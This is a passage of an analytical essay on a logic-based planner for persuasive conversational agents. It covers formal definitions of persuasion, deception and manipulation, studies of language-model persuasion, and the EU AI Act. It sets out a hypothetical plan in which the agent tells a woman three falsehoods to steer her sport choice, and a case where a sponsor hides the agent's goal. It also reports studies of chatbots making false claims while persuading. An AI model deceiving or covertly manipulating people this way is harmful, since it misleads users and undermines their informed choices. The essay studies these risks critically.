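| Sentence 1, women's ratings | 2.32 | 2.37 |
| Sentence 1, men's ratings | 2.33 | 1.98 |
| Sentence 2, women's ratings | 2.10 | 2.76 |
| Sentence 2, men's ratings | 2.02 | 2.62 |

For the first sentence, the transformation made almost no difference to women's ratings and lowered men's. The whole advantage comes from the second sentence. Cherni and colleagues were surprised that the choice of sentence affected ratings, because the clips were silent, and they call for a test with more sentences. Two sentences are too few to show how often the tool would help. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

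So neither study tested the planner. Lorini, Ochs and Sabouret describe a study that would test it by comparing an agent that has the full persuasive model with one that follows a predefined list of questions and has no persuasive behaviour. They recommend at least 30 people per condition, nearly twice as many as the coach study had. They also say that CoPains never tested the agent with people outside the laboratory. A researcher was present at every session with Jean, in person or by video call.

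The project did test the logic with human players in its second application, the cooperative card game Yōkai. Two players try to group 16 face-down cards by colour without talking, so each must infer what the other knows from the cards she looks at, moves or marks with a hint. The machine chooses one action at a time and puts a time on every belief, so "she did not know this card at time 3" no longer contradicts "she knows it at time 4". In ten sets of games, Fernandez and colleagues found that human-machine pairs completed 267 colour groups and human pairs completed 216, with the human-machine pairs doing better in every set. The tutorial does not describe the players, and the machine has an advantage because it never forgets a card. The players also share a goal, so the result is little evidence of how well the machine would persuade someone who is reluctant.

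### Joining the planner to a language model

People rarely talk in yes-or-no answers, but the planner works only with formulas. Lorini, Ochs and Sabouret propose using a large language model to translate in both directions. If a woman says that she sits in the car for two hours a day and then at a desk, the language model would turn this into "she believes that she commutes" and "she believes that she has an office job". The planner would revise its beliefs and choose the next speech act, which the language model would put into words that suit the conversation. Another program could check the wording for anything likely to cause stress. Lorini's October 2024 talk adds a module for reasoning about norms and another for working out causal explanations. Both the paper and the talk present the combination as a challenge for future research.

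Combining the planner with a language model would make the conversation more natural, but the planner's guarantee would cover only the planning itself. If the language model records "I suppose exercise might help" as a firm belief, the planner will compute a plan that is correct for that belief but may not suit the actual person. When the language model puts the plan into words, it may also add a claim or a promise that isn't in the plan.

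The argument for keeping the planner is that language models "have no representation of the human's cognitive state" and no control over the effects of their words on it. The first claim is right in the sense that a language model on its own has no belief base that an engineer can inspect to see which beliefs it attributes to the user. Showing that the model has no internal representation of those beliefs is much harder. Lorini's own slides show a language model answering a simple question about somebody's mental state acceptably and a more complex one badly, which looks more like an unreliable ability than a missing one.

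*Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) gives the sceptics some support, concluding that GPT-4's apparent theory of mind looks like statistical association rather than reasoning. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the finding can't settle what current systems do. Failing a task is also weak evidence about what a model represents, since the model may hold the information and not use it. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) studies a related ability, "interlocutor awareness", which means identifying a conversation partner and adapting to its characteristics. The partners are other language models, so the study is only indirect evidence of whether a model keeps track of what a human user believes and wants.

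The second claim, about control, is a better reason to keep the planner. Language models can change people's opinions without one, but the planner records the machine's reasons. If the machine tells a woman that her life is sedentary, an engineer can look up which of her answers led to that remark, which belief the remark was supposed to produce, and which rule connected the two.

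## How to judge whether the persuasion is acceptable

In *Cognitive Planning for Persuasive Multimodal Interaction*, Lorini and colleagues warn that a machine with sophisticated persuasive abilities could manipulate people, give them false beliefs, or get them to do dangerous or illegal things. They propose writing ethical requirements in the same formal language as the machine's model of the human, so that the planner has to comply with them. CoPains did not do this, and the rest of the paper does not discuss the subject.

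The published planner does contain one rule of this kind. In the sport example, the machine may tell the woman only what it believes.

### The rule against false statements

Fernandez Davila and colleagues write that their preconditions stop the machine from spreading "fake news", meaning anything it does not implicitly believe. But they wrote those preconditions only for this example. The general definition of a planning problem lets the designer attach any condition in the planning language to an utterance, including one that is always met.

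Suppose a designer deletes the requirement that the machine believe what it says and changes nothing else. The machine must still state a sport's danger level first and give the woman a justification before it calls the sport ideal. The paper's definitions then allow the following plan, which is not in the paper itself:

| Step | Statement | According to the machine's own table | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
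| 1 | Swimming has a low level of danger | true | satisfies the danger-first rule |
| 2 | Swimming is a land sport | false (water) | matches her desire for a land sport |
| 3 | Its intensity is medium | false (high) | matches her desire for medium intensity |
| 4 | Its location is mixed | true | shows that it is not only indoors |
| 5 | Its cost is medium | true | removes her condition on expensive sports |
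| 6 | Swimming is ideal for you | false | completes the potential intention |

The plan works because each utterance changes only what the machine believes about her beliefs. The machine can store "swimming is a water sport" next to "she believes that swimming is a land sport" without contradiction. The definition of a potential intention doesn't rule out false beliefs either. Despite the comparison with justified true belief, it requires only that she has the belief and a justification for it, not that the belief is true. The justification consists of other things she believes, which can also be false.

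A real woman, unlike the one in the model, would not believe that swimming is a land sport, but she might well believe a false claim about intensity or price. Without the rule, there is a six-step plan like this for each of the eight sports. If the machine tried the sports in the order of the paper's table, it would recommend swimming, which comes first, and never consider tennis.

### What the rule leaves open

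The rule applies to each statement separately, so it does not restrict which true statements the machine chooses. Every statement in the tennis plan is honest, but the plan leaves out the price and the alternative of soccer. Someone who wanted to sell tennis lessons would only have to put tennis first in the list.

The machine can also be sincerely wrong. In the counselling dialogue, it assumes that anyone with an office job and a long commute in traffic has a sedentary life. It would tell an office worker with such a commute that her life is sedentary, even if she spent every evening digging her garden. The rule would not prevent this, because the machine believes what it is saying.

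If the belief base contained a contradiction, the rule would have no effect, because the machine would implicitly believe everything, including that swimming is a land sport.

The rule also does not limit the goal. Suppose a tennis club changed the machine's goal from her having a potential intention to choose some sport to her having a potential intention to choose tennis. The same six true statements would still be a solution, and she could not tell from the conversation which goal the machine had.

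### Deception and manipulation in logic

Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, a paper that Lorini co-wrote, give formal definitions of three ways in which an agent i can act on an agent j:

- persuades(i, j, φ) = Kᵢ [i dstit] X Bⱼφ
- influences(i, j, φ) = Kᵢ [i dstit] X [j rstit] φ
- deceives(i, j, φ) = persuades(i, j, φ) ∧ Bᵢ X ¬φ

Here Kᵢ means that i knows something given the choice she is making, Bᵢ means that she believes it, and X means "at the next moment". The operator [i dstit] means that i's choice guarantees a result that was not already inevitable, and [j rstit] means that j guarantees a result if she chooses rationally. Agent i persuades j by knowingly making j believe φ, and influences j by knowingly ensuring that j's own rational choice leads to φ. Agent i deceives j by persuading j of something i believes to be false.

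In the paper's example, John has back pain, and an online bot tells him that a drug will cure it without causing dependency, although the bot knows the drug is addictive. John buys it, and his wife Ann then hides the pills. Both the bot and Ann influence John, but only the bot persuades him. Ann takes away an option, which the paper calls regimentation.

Bonnet and colleagues also classify deception by what the deceiver believes about its consequences. It is malevolent, as the bot's is, if she believes that the false belief will be bad for the other person, benevolent if she believes it will be good, and reckless if she doesn't know.

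These definitions cover only successful attempts, so they apply to the sport example only if the woman believes the machine. If she does, the tennis plan is persuasion without deception, and the swimming plan deceives her three times. The deception is reckless, because the machine has stored what she wants but not whether a false belief would do her good or harm. If the designer gave the machine the belief that these falsehoods will do her good by getting her to exercise, the deception would count as benevolent, and a health coach could excuse almost any lie in the same way.

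Bonnet and colleagues say they do not model deception through true statements as a separate category, but count it as persuasion. So by their definitions, the tennis club's machine does nothing worse than a neutral adviser does.

The definition of manipulation in Leturc and Bonnet (2020), *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, does separate the two. An agent manipulates a victim if he deliberately uses her as an instrument and makes sure that she doesn't find out. Apart from a technical clause, the basic form is

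Eᵈᵢ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬Kⱼ Eᵈᵢ Eⱼφ).

Eⱼφ means that j's actions lead to φ, and Eᵈᵢ means that i deliberately brings something about. In manipulation, i deliberately gets j to bring about φ and deliberately keeps her from knowing that he did. Leturc and Bonnet count ordinary advertising as influence, because the advertiser's aim is no secret, and advertising with subliminal images as manipulation. Robbery at gunpoint is coercion, because the robber wants his victim to know what he is doing.

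By this definition, an assistant that openly helps a woman choose a sport does not manipulate her. The tennis club's machine manipulates her if the club designed it to hide whose goal it serves and she then takes up tennis, even if everything it says is true. Leaving the goal unmentioned counts as manipulation only if the concealment is deliberate, because the definition excludes side effects.

The planning language can express such concealment. A goal could include "she does not believe that a tennis club set this goal". The language can also require disclosure, by the same means as the danger-first rule. A precondition could make the machine tell her who set its goal before it recommends anything. For this, the designer would have to add a fact about the sponsor, an utterance that discloses it and a stricter precondition.

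In *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025) also define manipulation in a way that does not require falsehoods. Their three conditions are a change of belief, concealment and intent. They give arguments a strength between 0 and 1 and track how the listener's beliefs shift during a conversation. Their example comes from the real case of a man who told a chatbot that he thought his purpose was to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called this wise and, when he asked why, told him that he was well trained. In their model, the strength of this belief rises from 0.2 to 0.8, past a threshold of 0.3.

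But their condition for concealment is too broad. An argument meets it whenever it supports a conclusion through intermediate steps and the listener does not also believe in a direct link. In the counselling dialogue, the machine argues that the woman's office job and commute make her life sedentary, and that she therefore needs sport. If she accepts both steps but sees no direct link between her job and sport, the argument counts as concealed, so ordinary reasoning could count as manipulation. A better test is Leturc and Bonnet's question of whether the speaker hides what he is trying to achieve.

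### Whose interests the machine serves

There is a good case for this kind of persuasion because the machine appeals to desires the person already has and gives reasons she can dispute. If it recommends tennis because tennis is a land sport of medium intensity, she can answer that she hates rackets. When Ann hid John's pills, she gave him no chance to dispute her reasons.

The obvious objection is that CoPains is paternalistic, because it set out to change people's habits in their own interest but its designers decided what that interest was. The machine has to work with the person's own desires and fails if none of them supports its goal, but this only partly answers the objection, because the machine asks only about desires that would help its plan. A woman may want to spend her evenings with her children, which is a good reason not to join a tennis club. The planner in the counselling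 example would not ask about this, because a "yes" would bring it no closer to its goal. A fairer machine would need a precondition that made it ask for reasons against exercise before arguing for it.

The persuaded person's freedom to refuse doesn't help much in judging whether the persuasion is acceptable. Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, define influence as making sure that every rational choice of the other person leads to the desired action. In their example, an apple, a banana and a pear are on a table. One person eats the apple, knowing that the other prefers bananas to pears and will now take the banana. The second person takes it voluntarily, although the first has settled the outcome. Lorini and Sartor also count threats and rewards as influence of this kind. If a person acts freely even under a threat, her freedom in this sense can't show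 that the persuasion was acceptable.

Another objection is that the planner will pursue any goal it is given. So will a human salesman, but an auditor can at least read the planner's goal, which is written as a formula, along with the preconditions and the machine's beliefs about the person. This protects the woman only if someone does the audit, because she sees only the statements.

The defence that the machine gives reasons also applies only to what it says. The project's tool for making a character's face more persuasive doesn't rely on reasons, and it would make a false statement more persuasive as easily as a true one.

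### Truth and trust in experiments with language models

Large experiments on language models show why a rule about truth matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The most effective prompt told the model to use facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be persuasive. But it made some models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this prompt, compared with 78 per cent under the others.

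The false claims were probably a by-product of trying to persuade. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a bot that runs out of accurate evidence has to start "grasping at straws". A cognitive planner with the truth rule would instead find no plan if no true statements led to its goal.

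An instruction to a language model is a weaker safeguard than a precondition. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to persuade other agents without fabricating anything, and found false claims in 57 per cent of those conversations. So if a language model puts the planner's statements into words, its output needs a separate check.

The same experiments weaken the case for the planner as a means of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one. They gave the models people's opinions and, in some conditions, demographic details. This information may matter less in a political argument than a dislike of water does in choosing a sport. Still, the titles of two 2026 papers state their main findings, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and *Large Language Models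 Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. A company that only wants to persuade people may therefore see little need for a planner with an explicit model of the person. The better argument for such a planner is that it gives the designer control over what the machine says.

It's unclear how far these results apply to health coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly concerned public policy and used participants from the US and UK. Its own experiments also cover finance and health, and include participants in India.

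Trust is a problem even if the machine never lies. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people reasoning questions and let them discuss five with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent respectively, and the researchers conclude that the two models were equally persuasive.

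A person soon finds out whether she enjoys tennis, but not whether it is protecting her heart. For much health advice, she would be like the participants who received no feedback. The planner assumes by default that she will believe the machine. In these cases she often won't, and when she does, her belief is poor evidence that the machine is trustworthy. A designer could have the machine name its sources and say how certain each claim is. However, the logic has no degrees of belief, so the planner would state a guess and an established fact with equal confidence.

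### The EU AI Act and a health coach

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) applies if a system meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
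- It thereby leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. This matters for a coach or companion robot for older people.

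The bot that sold John an addictive drug would probably meet all four conditions of the first ban, but the honest tennis plan would not. Although the swimming plan is deceptive and changes the woman's decision, a few hours in a pool are unlikely to cause her significant harm. Harm would be more likely if she had a heart condition that made intense exercise dangerous, because the machine falsely tells her that the intensity is only medium. The ban can apply even if the provider did not intend the harm. Because it depends on significant harm, the ban does not require a health coach to be honest in general, but consumer protection law may still forbid the lie.

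Under the Act's recitals, the ban should also not affect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, for instance with the patient's explicit consent. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about the system's aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide. A coach that stated its goal and followed the truth rule would fit this description of lawful persuasion well.

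Article 50 also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It does not require the tennis club's machine to say that it works for the club.
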